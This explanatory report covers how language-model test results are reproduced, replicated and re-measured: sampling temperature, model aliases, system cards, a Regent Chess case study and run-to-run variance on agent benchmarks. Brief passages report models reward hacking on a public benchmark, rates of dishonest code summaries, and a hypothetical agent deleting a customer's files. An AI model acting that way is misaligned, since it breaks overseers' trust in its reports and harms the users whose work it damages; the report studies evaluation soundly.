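# What replication means for AI models that sample randomly and keep changing

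## How a language model is run, served and tested

Replication means repeating a study with newly collected data to see whether its finding holds up. For language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, the finding is usually a number, such as the share of programming tasks a model solved or the share of dangerous requests it refused. These numbers are hard to check because a model can give two different answers to the same question a minute apart, and the company that runs it can change or withdraw it. Much of the difficulty comes from how models produce text and how companies serve them to the public.

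### From a request to an answer

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are chunks of text. A short, common word is often a single token, while a long or rare one may take several. Software cuts each request into tokens, and the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, based on how well that token would continue the text so far. A formula turns the scores into probabilities, and the software draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the end of the text. The model then computes new scores for the next position, and the process repeats until it produces a marker for the end of the answer.

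Take the request "Complete this sentence: the capital of Australia is". Suppose that only three tokens have any real chance of coming next, and that the model scores Canberra at 2.0, Sydney at 1.3 and Melbourne at 0.2. (The numbers are made up, and a real model spreads a little probability over its whole vocabulary.) The formula is

probability of a token = exp(score / T) ÷ the sum of exp(score / T) over all tokens

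where exp is the exponential function and T is the temperature, the setting that controls how random the draw is. At T = 1 the three exponentials are 7.39, 3.67 and 1.22, which add up to 12.28, so Canberra gets 7.39 / 12.28, or 60%. Sydney gets 30% and Melbourne 10%. To make the draw, the software generates a random number between 0 and 1. Below 0.60 the answer is Canberra, from 0.60 to 0.90 it is Sydney, and above that it is Melbourne. A 0.71 gives Sydney, and the model now has to continue a sentence that already has Sydney in it.

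Changing T changes the probabilities and leaves the scores alone (percentages rounded):

| Temperature | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 78% | 19% | 2% |
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 2 | 47% | 33% | 19% |

A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between the scores, and a temperature above 1 narrows them. A temperature of zero would make the formula divide by zero, so the software instead always takes the token with the highest score.

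Someone who asked the same model this question many times would therefore find it right 47%, 60%, 78% or 100% of the time, depending only on the temperature. A temperature of zero is not always more accurate. If the scores of Canberra and Sydney were swapped, the model would be wrong every time at temperature zero but still right about 30% of the time at temperature 1.

The longer an answer is, the more likely it is to include a token other than the likeliest one. If the likeliest token has a 99% chance at every step, the chance of drawing it 500 times in a row is 0.99 to the power of 500, which is under 1%. Many current models write out long reasoning before they answer, and one unlikely token early on can change everything after it.

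Two related settings cut unlikely tokens out of the draw. Top_k keeps only the k likeliest tokens (with k = 2, Melbourne drops out, and Canberra and Sydney split the draw about 67 to 33), and top_p keeps the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to p. Outsiders can't always control the sampling settings. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a blogger's round-up of that month's releases, reports that Anthropic tells users of its Claude Fable 5.2 model to leave out temperature, top_p and top_k, so a tester of that model has to accept whatever sampling Anthropic applies. Even when a user can set the temperature to zero, answers still vary a little. *Best Practice*, a guide for independent testers from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, attributes this to causes other than sampling, such as the way providers process requests in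 batches.

### Weights, services and names

A model computes the scores from its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The weights are stored in a very large file. Some developers publish this file, so anyone with enough hardware can keep a copy and run the same model years later. The leading companies mostly don't publish theirs. TecAdmin lists eight models that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba released in November 2026, and outsiders can't download any of them. They can use these models only through an API (application programming interface), which lets a user's program send text over the internet to the provider's computers and get text back.

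Users interact with a service, and the model's weights are only one part of it. The provider may put standing instructions, known as a system prompt, in front of the user's text. Other software routes the request to a machine, screens it for forbidden content and makes the draw. In *Model IDs and versioning*, a documentation page for programmers, Anthropic promises not to update the weights or configuration behind a model's identifier. It also warns that the request router, the safety classifiers (programs that screen for harmful content) and the sampling logic can change, and that such changes occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour. Since the sampling logic governs the draw, answers can change even if the weights stay the same.

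Two services can also use the same weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model in two configurations. Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain biology and cybersecurity tasks. A biology test run on Fable could record a refusal where Mythos, with the same weights, would have answered.

A tester chooses a model by putting a name in the request to the provider. The name can identify a snapshot, which is a dated model version with a fixed identifier, or it can be an alias, which the provider can point to a new version. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, "claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929" is a snapshot and "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias for the most recent Sonnet 4.5 snapshot. In its documentation from that period, Anthropic said it typically moved aliases to a new snapshot within a week of release,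 and recommended the dated names to anyone who needed consistent behaviour.

Anthropic then dropped the dates, and from the 4.6 generation on, the short name is itself the snapshot. The name "claude-sonnet-4-6" in a paper therefore refers to a fixed version, whereas "claude-sonnet-4-5" is a pointer that can move. A reader who finds the two names in different papers would naturally take them for the same kind of label. Anthropic describes the belief that the newer names move as a common misconception.

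OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, also updates models without changing their names. According to its *Changelog*, it updated the model behind the name "chat-latest" on 6 August 2026. On 28 May 2026, it announced an update to GPT-5.5 Instant, in ChatGPT and in the API, and kept the same name. Two people who tested "GPT-5.5 Instant", one in April and one in June, could therefore have recorded the same name for different systems.

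Even paying customers can lose track of which model names will keep working. When OpenAI announced it would shut down four dated GPT-5 snapshots on 10 December 2026, a customer running a product on the snapshot "gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07" asked on the company's forum, in *Clarification needed*, whether the alias "gpt-5-mini" would still work.

### What a test consists of

A single question or task in a test, such as the question about Australia, is usually called an item. The Network, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union, calls one attempt at an item a "trial". A run is one pass of a model through the whole test.

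The scaffold (some people call it a harness) is the software that surrounds a model during a test. For a quiz, it is just a few lines of code that paste the question into a template and store the reply. It matters far more for an agent, a system that works through a task in a loop and uses tools such as a web browser or a program that executes code. The scaffold for an agent runs the loop, passes the results of each tool back to the model, controls what the model can still see from earlier steps, and may allow it to try again after a failure. The same weights may therefore solve more or fewer tasks with a different scaffold.

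A grader then decides whether each answer is good. For the capital of Australia, the grader can be a simple rule that checks whether the reply contains the word "Canberra", though it would wrongly pass "Sydney, not Canberra". Human graders can catch that mistake, but they are slow and expensive, so for essays, advice or long pieces of code testers often use another language model to mark answers against a written rubric. The Network advises testers to compare such a judge with human markers on a representative sample, and to weigh its use against simpler rules that give the same mark every time. Because the judge also draws its tokens at random, it can mark the same answer right today and wrong tomorrow.

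The last step is to compute the score, which can be done in several ways. Suppose a tester runs three independent trials of the Australian question at a temperature where the model is right 60% of the time. The expected average over the trials is 60%. If the tester instead counts the item as solved when at least two of the three answers are right, the expected score is 65%. If one right answer is enough, a rule called pass@3, it is 94%. All of these are legitimate. Pass@3 measures whether someone with three tries could get a correct answer from the model, and the average measures how often a user will get one. A reader who sees only "94%" in a press release can't tell which the tester measured.

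### Capability claims and safety claims

Most of the scores that matter for AI safety first appear in a system card, a report that a developer publishes about a model's risks, its test results and the precautions around its release. System cards are long, and they change after publication. The June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 runs to 319 pages, according to Digital Applied (2026), a company blog. Two days after Anthropic published this *System Card* (2026), it corrected several figures that had "Mythos" in place of "Fable", and replaced "max effort" with "high effort" as the setting at which Fable 5 did best on one of the tests. Anyone who tried to repeat that result before the correction would have used the wrong setting. OpenAI publishes some of its corrections and updates as separate addenda, such as the one in its *Deployment safety* collection for an October 2026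 update to GPT-6 Luna.

A capability claim is about what a model can do. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, Anthropic reports that the model matched or beat Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 on every cybersecurity test in the card. A safety claim is about how a model behaves, or how well the safeguards around it hold. The same card has one of these too: when testers sent a single harmful request with no further conversation, Opus 5.5 gave a harmless response slightly less often than Opus 5 did, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. (Developers do publish unflattering results about their own models, and this is one.)

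Developers can report both capability and safety claims as percentages from their own tests, but the testers have different aims for each. Digital Applied quotes two such results from the Fable 5 card: a score of 29.3% on a coding test, against 13.4% for the older Opus 4.8, and a 4.6% rate of dishonest code summaries, against 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6. For a capability claim, testers usually try to get the model's best performance, and a poor prompt or clumsy scaffold makes the result too low. For a safety claim, they count failures, some of them very rare, and the result depends heavily on which requests they chose and how hard they tried to make the model fail.

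A test result also depends on which parts of the service the testers switched on. Anthropic tested how Opus 5.5 behaves as an agent without the additional safeguards it applies for customers, and the model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of any model in the comparison. For a test of covert influence campaigns, it used a "helpful-only" variant with reduced safety training, so that result comes from different weights than the ones customers get. Both choices are reasonable, since removing whatever makes a model refuse helps testers find out what it could do. But a customer who repeated either test on the public service could get a different result even if neither side made a mistake.

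Some safety claims rest on material that only the developer has. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, another OpenAI model, in a simulation built on more than 54,000 tasks from the company's internal use of Codex, its coding agent. The sample is large and probably more realistic than most public tests, but outsiders can't simply download the tasks and repeat the comparison.

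### Who relies on these claims

Developers use test results to decide which models to release and with what restrictions, so inaccurate measurements can lead to the wrong level of protection. In its card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI treats all three models as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk under its Preparedness Framework (the company's rules for linking dangerous capabilities to precautions), and it sets their safeguards accordingly. Anthropic judged that Opus 5.5 could help synthesize known chemical or biological weapons but not novel ones, and released the model with the biological safeguards it already used for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

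Governments have also begun to rely on such measurements. The Network notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate reproducibility, as well as validity inside and outside the test. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government standards body, published draft guidance on automated tests of language models in January 2026 and expects the results to inform decisions about buying and using AI. The announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, says that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluation "are only beginning to emerge".

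Most of the numbers come from the companies whose products they describe. TecAdmin warns that every benchmark figure in its round-up is the vendor's own. Disputes over the companies' judgements are hard to settle from outside, because readers without access to the models have little to rely on except what people with access report. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz's commentary on Anthropic's card for its November 2026 models, objects to the company's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed a threshold for how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. He cites an estimated speed-up of about 1.9 times, and possibly up to 3, from METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems. He notes that the estimate is for a different internal model, so his objection depends on his judgement that the two are close in capability.

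Some independent testing of AI models is now public. Gray Swan (2026), a company that tests AI models for safety, launched a public tracker on 1 December with 17 benchmarks. One of them tests for "reward hacking", which means satisfying the letter of a task's scoring without doing the task. In that test, a group of Anthropic and OpenAI models cheated to get a good result on between 0.7% and 9.5% of attempts. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it states that it pays for the public ones itself and keeps full editorial control. Somebody who doubted the 9.5% could recompute it from the published results, put the same tasks to the same model again if both are still available, or test whatever model has that name today. These are different checks, and they could easily give different results.

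## Reproduction, replication and re-measurement as three different checks

Other sciences have names for most of these checks, but they don't agree on which name goes with which check. The clearest definitions are in the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019). The report defines reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same input data, methods, code and conditions of analysis. It defines replicability as getting consistent results across studies that ask the same scientific question and each collect their own data. One study replicates another if their results are consistent given the uncertainty in what they study.

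The committee expects different things of reproduction and replication. If researchers publish their data and code, someone else should usually be able to recompute their numbers exactly. But in several systematic attempts across a variety of fields, more than half of the recomputations failed, mainly because the original researchers hadn't supplied enough detail about their data, code and workflow. With new data, even a careful and honest study may not replicate, and a single replication attempt can't conclusively prove or refute a claim.

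### Other vocabularies

Metrology, the science of measurement, classifies repeated measurements by what changes between them. JCGM (2012), the committee behind the field's international vocabulary, defines repeatability conditions as the same procedure, operators, equipment and place, with measurements a short time apart. Intermediate precision conditions keep the procedure and the place but allow more time to pass and some things to change, such as the operator or the calibration. Reproducibility conditions involve different places, operators and measuring systems, and the systems may even use different procedures. The committee also advises stating which conditions changed and which stayed the same, as far as is practical.

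The distinction has a simple mathematical form, which Plesser (2018), in *Reproducibility vs. Replicability*, quotes from a chemistry textbook:

s_R² = s_r² + s_L²

Here s_r is the spread (the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance from the average) of results within one laboratory, s_L is the spread due to differences between laboratories, and s_R is the spread to expect when comparing results from different laboratories. Suppose repeated runs of a benchmark in one laboratory have a spread of 1 percentage point, and differences in how laboratories set up the benchmark add a spread of 3 points. Then s_R is the square root of 1 + 9, or about 3.2 points. Two scores 5 points apart would be surprising if they came from the same laboratory, but not if they came from different ones.

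In metrology, "reproducibility" means that results agree even though nearly everything about the measurement has changed, while for the National Academies it means that they agree when nothing has changed. Barba (2018), in *Terminologies for Reproducible Research*, found groups using such terms "in utter contradiction with each other". The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists, has itself used conflicting definitions. Under the 2016 definitions that Plesser quotes, an independent group that gets the same result with the original author's materials has replicated it. Under the ACM definitions in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025), the same group has reproduced it. (The passage that Plesser quotes as metrology's definition of reproducibility conditions is actually the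 2012 vocabulary's definition of intermediate precision.) Machine-learning researchers have added more terms. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) describes a scheme in which an experiment can be "analysis reproducible" even if a repeat has a different outcome, as long as the same analysis and interpretation still apply.

None of these vocabularies has a good word for retesting a commercial model after its provider has changed it. This report calls such retesting re-measurement. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, an attempt to repeat published studies of such models, concludes that this kind of work fits neither of the ACM's definitions, partly because the models change.

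### The checks applied to a language model

For a language model, the "data" of a test are the model's answers. Reproduction therefore means recomputing the score from the original answers, and replication means collecting new answers from the same model with the same test procedure. Re-measurement means giving the test to whatever model the provider serves now. Testers also use a narrower check, replay, in which they send an identical request again and compare the two answers byte for byte. Replay checks a single answer, not a finding, but people often bring it up in arguments about whether a result is reproducible.

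| | Reproduction | Replay | Replication | Re-measurement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | Not needed | Same | Same | Whatever the provider serves now |
| Served system | Not needed | Same | Same | Whatever the provider runs now |
| Scaffold | Original scoring code and analysis | Same request, byte for byte | Same | Same, if it still works |
| Tasks | Same | Same, often only a few | Same | Same |
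| Random draws | None: the tester reads the original answers from storage | Same, or none at temperature zero | New | New |
| Agreement shows | The published number follows from the records | This request still gets the same answer | The finding recurs and was not just a lucky run | The present system scores about as well as the old one did |
| Disagreement shows | An error or gap in the records, the code or the published number | Random sampling, nondeterminism or a change in the service | The old score was a fluke, or something that should have stayed the same did not | The present system, or something else in the test, differs |

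An outsider can rarely confirm the entries marked "same" for the weights and the served system, so a tester who tries to replicate a result on a commercial service may be re-measuring without knowing it.

### One claim, four checks

Suppose a developer reports in March that model M solves 62% of benchmark B, which has 500 tasks. The developer ran the benchmark ten times, got scores between 60% and 64%, and published all 5,000 answers with the scoring code.

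To reproduce the claim, an outsider runs the scoring code on the published answers. If the code counts 3,100 correct answers, the 62% follows from the records. If it counts 2,900, the score is 58%, and the model can't have caused the difference, because nobody has run it again. The developer may have left out some failed attempts, used a different version of the code or made a typing error.

Scoring code can change a result substantially. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) scored one stored set of answers to 1,319 mathematics problems with three rules for finding the final answer in the text. A rule that took the last number in the text gave a score of 90.37%, a stricter rule that took the number after a fixed marker gave 87.87%, and a looser rule gave 54.59%. An outsider who has the answers but not the rule could therefore miss the published score by more than 30 points, even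 if neither the model nor the developer's arithmetic is at fault.

Reproduction can also repeat an undetected error in the code and give the same wrong result, as the National Academies point out. If the grader for benchmark B passes answers like "Sydney, not Canberra", every reproduction will give the same inflated 62%. If the grader is itself a language model, the outsider needs the stored marks as well as the stored answers, since marking the answers again would add new random draws. For computing steps that nobody can repeat exactly, the National Academies recommend publishing the outputs.

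The outsider might also try a replay by sending M the exact request for task 17 again. If the developer used a temperature above zero, the outsider should expect a different answer, which isn't evidence for or against the 62%. At temperature zero, a different answer suggests nondeterminism or a change in the service, but the new answer may still be correct. Even if M repeated all 500 of its old answers word for word, the outsider would learn only that the service still behaves as it did in March, not whether the grader was reliable.

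To replicate the March result, the outsider runs the benchmark again with the same snapshot of M, the same scaffold and the same settings. An average of 61% would support the developer's claim, but an average of 53% would put it in doubt, because the developer's own runs never went below 60%. The developer may have published its ten best runs out of thirty, or the outsider may have set something up differently without noticing, and finding out which would take more work. How far apart two scores must be to count as different is a statistical question with its own methods.

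A successful replication can still miss a systematic error, which metrologists define as one that stays constant, or varies predictably, when someone repeats the measurement. A faulty grader produces this kind of error, and no number of fresh runs with the same grader will reveal it.

Suppose instead that the outsider doesn't run the benchmark until October. By then the provider has pointed the name M at a new version, which scores 53%, the same as in the failed replication. This time the score can't refute the March claim, because that claim was about the model served in March. That model may well have solved 62% of the tasks even if the October model solves 53%. A score of 62% in October wouldn't confirm the March claim either, since a different model could reach the same total by solving different tasks.

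The October score can still be evidence about March. If the provider had described the update as a minor fix and the score had fallen from 62% to 20%, a reader could reasonably start to doubt the original test. But that doubt would depend on the provider's description being accurate and on minor fixes not having large effects. If the provider could show that nothing relevant had changed, the October test would count as a replication. Without such evidence, a headline like "M scores 53%, not 62%" doesn't distinguish a possible error by the developer from a possible change in the product.

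### A case where the checks come apart

Joshi (2026), in *Replication Without Persistence in Hosted LLMs*, applied most of these checks to one finding. The test uses Regent Chess, a chess variant in which each player can secretly transfer royal status from the king to another piece. A player wins by capturing the opponent's royal piece, called the Regent. On every turn, the software prompts the model for a move and for the probability that the Regent is on each of several squares. The game engine tracks the Regent's actual position, so Joshi can score each probability.

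The loss for a square is (p − y)², where p is the probability the model gave that the Regent is there and y is 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't. Joshi compares this with the loss of a guesser who gives each of the opponent's remaining pieces the same probability. Say ten pieces remain and the model gives 0.8 to a square where the Regent isn't. The model's loss is 0.64, and the guesser's is 0.1², or 0.01. If the Regent had been there, the model's loss would have been 0.04 and the guesser's 0.81. The reported score is the model's average loss minus the guesser's, so a positive score means the model did worse than the guesser.

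In an earlier study, Joshi had found that Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did badly at this. Across two sets of games, it captured 62 pieces that it had rated at least 50% likely to be the Regent, and it was right about one of them. The new study begins by running the original test set-up on new games, and then changes the set-up and the model. The main results, with 95% confidence intervals (ranges that express the uncertainty from playing a limited number of games), are these:

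| Model name | Test set-up | Games | Score against even guessing | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (earlier study) | Original | 60 | +0.0696 | +0.0428 to +0.0937 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Original | 100 | +0.0530 | +0.0329 to +0.0714 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, same day as the row above | Rebuilt | 100 | +0.0101 | −0.0036 to +0.0234 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, another period | Rebuilt | 150 | +0.0242 | +0.0108 to +0.0363 |
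| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Rebuilt | 150 | −0.0131 | −0.0155 to −0.0108 |

The finding recurred on new games, and Joshi calls this a replication. The deficit was 0.0166 smaller than before, but the interval for that difference runs from −0.0483 to +0.0157, so the data are compatible with both no change and a fairly large one. The model name was the same, but Joshi has no record of which version Google served under it on either occasion. That matters less because the finding recurred. If the deficit had vanished, nobody could have told whether the original finding was false or the model had changed.

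Joshi ran a rebuilt version of the test the same day, under the same model name. The deficit shrank by 0.0429 (95% interval 0.0182 to 0.0667), about four fifths of its size. In metrology's terms, the measuring system had changed. Six things differed between the two set-ups, including whether the model received one request for both its move and its probabilities or two separate ones, and whether the software asked it to think before answering. Joshi changed all six together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Joshi also ran the two sets of games one after the other instead of alternating between them, so a change in Google's service during the day could have contributed.

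Both set-ups discard answers that break the format rules, so the set-up can also affect which answers are scored. Even with the original set-up, the share of usable answers from the model fell from 82.3% in the earlier study to 72.1% in the new games.

When Joshi gave the rebuilt test to Gemini 3.7 Flash, the model did better than chance. Gemini 3.8 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 did too, in smaller supplementary tests. A reader of the earlier study who tested a newer Gemini model would have found the opposite result and could have wrongly concluded that the study was mistaken.

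The reversal is not a clean comparison of old and new versions, because Flash-Lite and Flash are also different product tiers. The newer model named about 8.4 squares per scored turn, against 4.5 for the older one. Since the score averages over the squares the model chooses to name, Joshi trusts the score's sign more than its size. The newer models' advantage also shrinks later in the game. When Joshi counts only positions from the 14th half-move on, the score of Gemini 3.7 Flash falls to −0.0053 and that of GPT-5.6 to about zero.

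The two Flash-Lite rows with the rebuilt set-up show a separate problem. Joshi had decided in advance to label an interval entirely above zero "REPLICATES" and an interval that includes zero "UNRESOLVED". The 100-game test got "UNRESOLVED" and the 150-game test got "REPLICATES", although both used the same model name and the same set-up. Their intervals overlap, so the two tests don't really conflict. The National Academies had warned that the best answer may be a degree of agreement rather than a pass or a fail.

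Joshi also had the numbers reproduced, and separately written scoring code matched every reported figure. An audit of a secondary analysis found that the code had overlooked en passant captures, in which a pawn captures another pawn without landing on that pawn's square. Fixing this added one position to each of three counts and did not change the main scores.

This is a preprint by a single author about one game with one computer opponent, and its main comparisons involve models from a single company. It can't show how often findings about AI models behave like this. It does show that the same finding can recur, depend heavily on the test set-up and not hold for the next model. Joshi recommends that anyone reporting such a finding state the model name, the testing period, the test set-up and the model's settings.

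### Whether a repeat has to be exact

Some researchers want a repeated test to return exactly the same answers, while others accept scores that agree within their uncertainty. Exactness is a reasonable goal because computers ought to be able to do the same thing twice, and when they do, checking a result takes no judgement. Jon Claerbout, a geophysicist who argued for reproducible computing in the 1990s, wrote that "a clerk can do it". With statistical agreement, someone has to decide how large a difference is acceptable, and a developer with a product to sell has a reason to accept a larger one.

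Exact repetition also helps find causes. If a tester changes one line of a prompt and everything else repeats exactly, any difference in the answer comes from that change. Verma recommends exact replay for tracking down bugs and for forensic audits. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's files in one run out of a thousand. An investigator wants to see that run again, and another thousand runs may not include anything like it, even if their failure rate is similar.

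The argument against requiring identical text is that most claims are about rates. "M solves 62% of benchmark B" can remain true even if M words its answers differently every time. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning for Health* (2019) similarly argues that getting precisely the same numbers under identical conditions is only a small part of what reproducibility should mean in machine learning. Verma's measurements support this, at least for one benchmark. When the software reused stored computations for prompts with the same beginning, a common way to save time, the text of the answers changed for 34% to 47% of prompts. The overall score on the mathematics problems barely moved, because between 1.1% and 2.0% of answers went from right to wrong and about as many went the other way. A tester who required identical text would have reported a serious failure despite the nearly unchanged score.

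Getting exactly the same score can even be misleading. If a developer fixes the random draws, the benchmark may return 62.0% every time because each run repeats the same draws. The developer may mistake this for precision, but the same model might score 59% or 65% with other draws, which only fresh runs would reveal.

Exact replay is also slow and often impossible. Verma lists what a tester must record for it, including the versions of the software and drivers, the type and number of processors, the other requests that the server handled at the same time, and what it had already stored from earlier ones. Even all of this doesn't guarantee identical output. One setting on the list, which stops the software from using a pre-recorded plan of its operations, cut the speed of a test system by 38%. Someone with their own copy of the weights can at least try an exact replay, but a customer of a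 commercial service can't see most of the items on the list, let alone control them. Joshi says nobody can make a hosted model produce identical answers.

Statistical agreement is the right standard for capability scores and refusal rates, because requiring identical answers would reject good measurements along with bad ones. It is still fair to require an exact match in reproduction, which only repeats the arithmetic on stored answers. For rare events like the deleted files, a complete stored transcript serves much of the purpose of a replay, because outsiders can read what the model did. But they can't learn from it whether the model would have done the same after a small change to the prompt. For that, they need access to the same model and enough fresh runs for the rare event to happen again.

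## Random sampling and how many runs a score needs

To judge whether two scores agree, a tester has to know how much a score varies by chance. The model may do better or worse when it runs the same tasks again, and it might have scored differently on a benchmark of other, similar tasks. Each source of variation has its own formula, and a tester who uses the wrong one can mistake a successful replication for a failed one, or the reverse.

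### Two uncertainties in one score

Suppose a benchmark has n tasks, and a model has a fixed probability p_i of solving task i on any attempt. Count a solved task as 1 and a failed one as 0. The result on task i then has a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of p_i(1 − p_i). This is zero for a task that the model always solves or never solves, and it reaches its maximum of 0.25 when the model solves the task half the time. The score of a run is the sum of the n results divided by n. If the attempts are independent, their variances add up, and dividing a sum by n divides its variance by n². So for repeated runs on the same tasks,

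variance of the score = (1/n²) × Σ p_i(1 − p_i)

Suppose a model always solves 250 of 500 tasks, never solves 150, and solves the other 100 half the time. Its expected score is (250 + 50) / 500, or 60%. Only the 100 uncertain tasks make the score vary between runs. Each adds 0.25 to the variance of the number solved, so the variance of the score is (100 × 0.25) / 500², or 0.0001. The standard deviation is the square root of that, 0.01, or 1 percentage point. About 95% of runs will score between 58% and 62%.

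Now suppose the 500 tasks are a random sample from a large pool with the same mix, and a second tester draws a new sample. That sample might happen to contain 265 of the easy tasks, or only 240. A task drawn at random from the pool has an overall probability p of 0.6 of ending in success, so for one run on new tasks,

variance of the score ≈ p(1 − p) / n

which is 0.24 / 500, or 0.00048. The standard deviation is 2.2 points, and about 95% of such scores will fall between 56% and 64%.

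The 0.24 has two parts. The average of p_i(1 − p_i) over the tasks is 0.05, which comes from the randomness of the model's answers. The other 0.19 is the variance of the p_i, which measures how much the tasks differ in difficulty for this model. More runs reduce only the first part. If the first tester averages ten runs, the standard deviation on the same tasks falls from 1.0 to 0.3 points, but on new tasks it falls only from 2.2 to 2.0. Even with a million runs, the standard deviation on new tasks would be about 1.9, and only adding tasks would lower it further.

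Two models with the same score can also differ in how much they vary from run to run. A model that always solves the same 300 of 500 tasks scores exactly 60% every time, while one with a 60% chance on every task has a run-to-run standard deviation of 2.2 points. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) explains that users can learn to work around an agent's failures if it always fails on the same tasks, but not if it fails on different tasks each time. The comment draws on more than 500 benchmark runs of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily but reliability barely improved.

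The first formula assumes the attempts are independent. If a tool breaks or a server slows down for an hour, many tasks in the same run may fail together, and the real spread will be larger than the formula predicts.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, published as NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes two quantities that a score can estimate. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the benchmark's fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is performance on all potential questions similar to those. In the example, the 1.0 point is the uncertainty about benchmark accuracy after one run, and the 2.2 points are the uncertainty about generalized accuracy.

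Testers often use a single formula for both benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy: the standard deviation of the results divided by the square root of the number of questions. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, this gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy. Someone who repeats a test on the same questions and uses the wide interval could therefore accept a score well outside normal run-to-run variation. The opposite mistake is to run the same 500 tasks many times, get a very narrow interval, and claim that one model is better at programming in general. The two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

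Keller and colleagues recommend a method that other fields already use, the generalized linear mixed model. In a simple version, every AI model has an ability and every question has a difficulty, both of them just numbers, and the probability of a right answer is

exp(ability − difficulty) / (1 + exp(ability − difficulty))

An AI model with ability 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance for a question of difficulty 2. The software finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the answers. The method is "mixed" because it estimates each AI model's ability separately but assumes that the difficulties come from a common distribution, usually a bell curve. With that assumption, the method can estimate how the AI models would do on other questions from the same distribution.

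Keller and colleagues applied the method to 22 leading models and three benchmarks. Its estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to those from simple averaging, but with narrower intervals. The added precision depends on extra assumptions, some of which a tester can check against the data. The method also gives useful estimates of question difficulty. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the chemistry questions were especially difficult for the models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models.

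The method also separates the variance between questions from the variance between attempts at the same question. NIST compares two tasks from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard, on which a group of models averaged about 83%. In "Penguins in a Table", the models solve word problems about small tables, and in "Formal Fallacies" they judge whether an argument is logically valid. The models answered each penguin question more consistently from one attempt to the next, but the penguin questions differed more from each other. A tester should therefore expect close agreement when repeating the penguin questions and a larger change in the score when writing new ones.

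Someone replicating a published score usually uses the same tasks, so the relevant uncertainty is how much the score varies between runs. This is smaller than the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, and it can be measured directly by running the test again.

### How much real agents vary

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, did this for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from public software projects in which automated tests decide whether an agent's fix works. They combined three models with downloadable weights (Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2) with two scaffolds, their own nano-agent and the existing R2E-Gym. They tried each combination at the temperature the model's developer suggests and at temperature zero. They ran each of the twelve configurations ten times, for 60,000 attempts in total.

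The best and worst of the ten runs differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 points, depending on the configuration. The standard deviation ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. Setting the temperature to zero never reduced it, because model servers and test environments add variation of their own. At temperature zero it ranged from 1.0 to 1.8 points. (The abstract says that it exceeds 1.5 points "even at temperature 0", but that is clearly true of only three of the six configurations.)

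These standard deviations fit the formula. With the R2E-Gym scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the tasks on average. If it had a 34.4% chance of solving each task, the standard deviation would be 2.1 points. The measured value was 1.5, so about half the variance in task outcomes comes from the model's randomness and half from differences in difficulty between the tasks.

A small difference early in an attempt can decide the outcome. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two attempts by Qwen3-32B, both at temperature zero, to add a method to a class in the web framework Django. The first 93 tokens were identical. Then the model planned to search for the class in one attempt and to check the source code in the other. In the first attempt, it searched one assumed file and put the method in the wrong place, which broke the code. In the second, it searched the whole directory, found the right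 place and solved the task. With DeepSWE-preview on the nano-agent scaffold, half of the pairs of attempts had diverged by the fifth token at temperature 1, and by the 56th at temperature zero.

If an agent's score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points across runs, two runs will differ by more than 2 points about a third of the time, and by more than 4 points about once in twenty. Many papers and product announcements report a single run, and gains of 2 or 3 points are common, so readers usually can't tell whether such a gain is real.

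Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, gave coding agents a program that predicts which US flights will leave late and told them to improve it. The score is the chance that the delivered program ranks a randomly chosen late flight above a randomly chosen punctual one, measured on a million flights the agents never saw. The study combined three scaffolds with two models and ran each of the six pairings 52 times.

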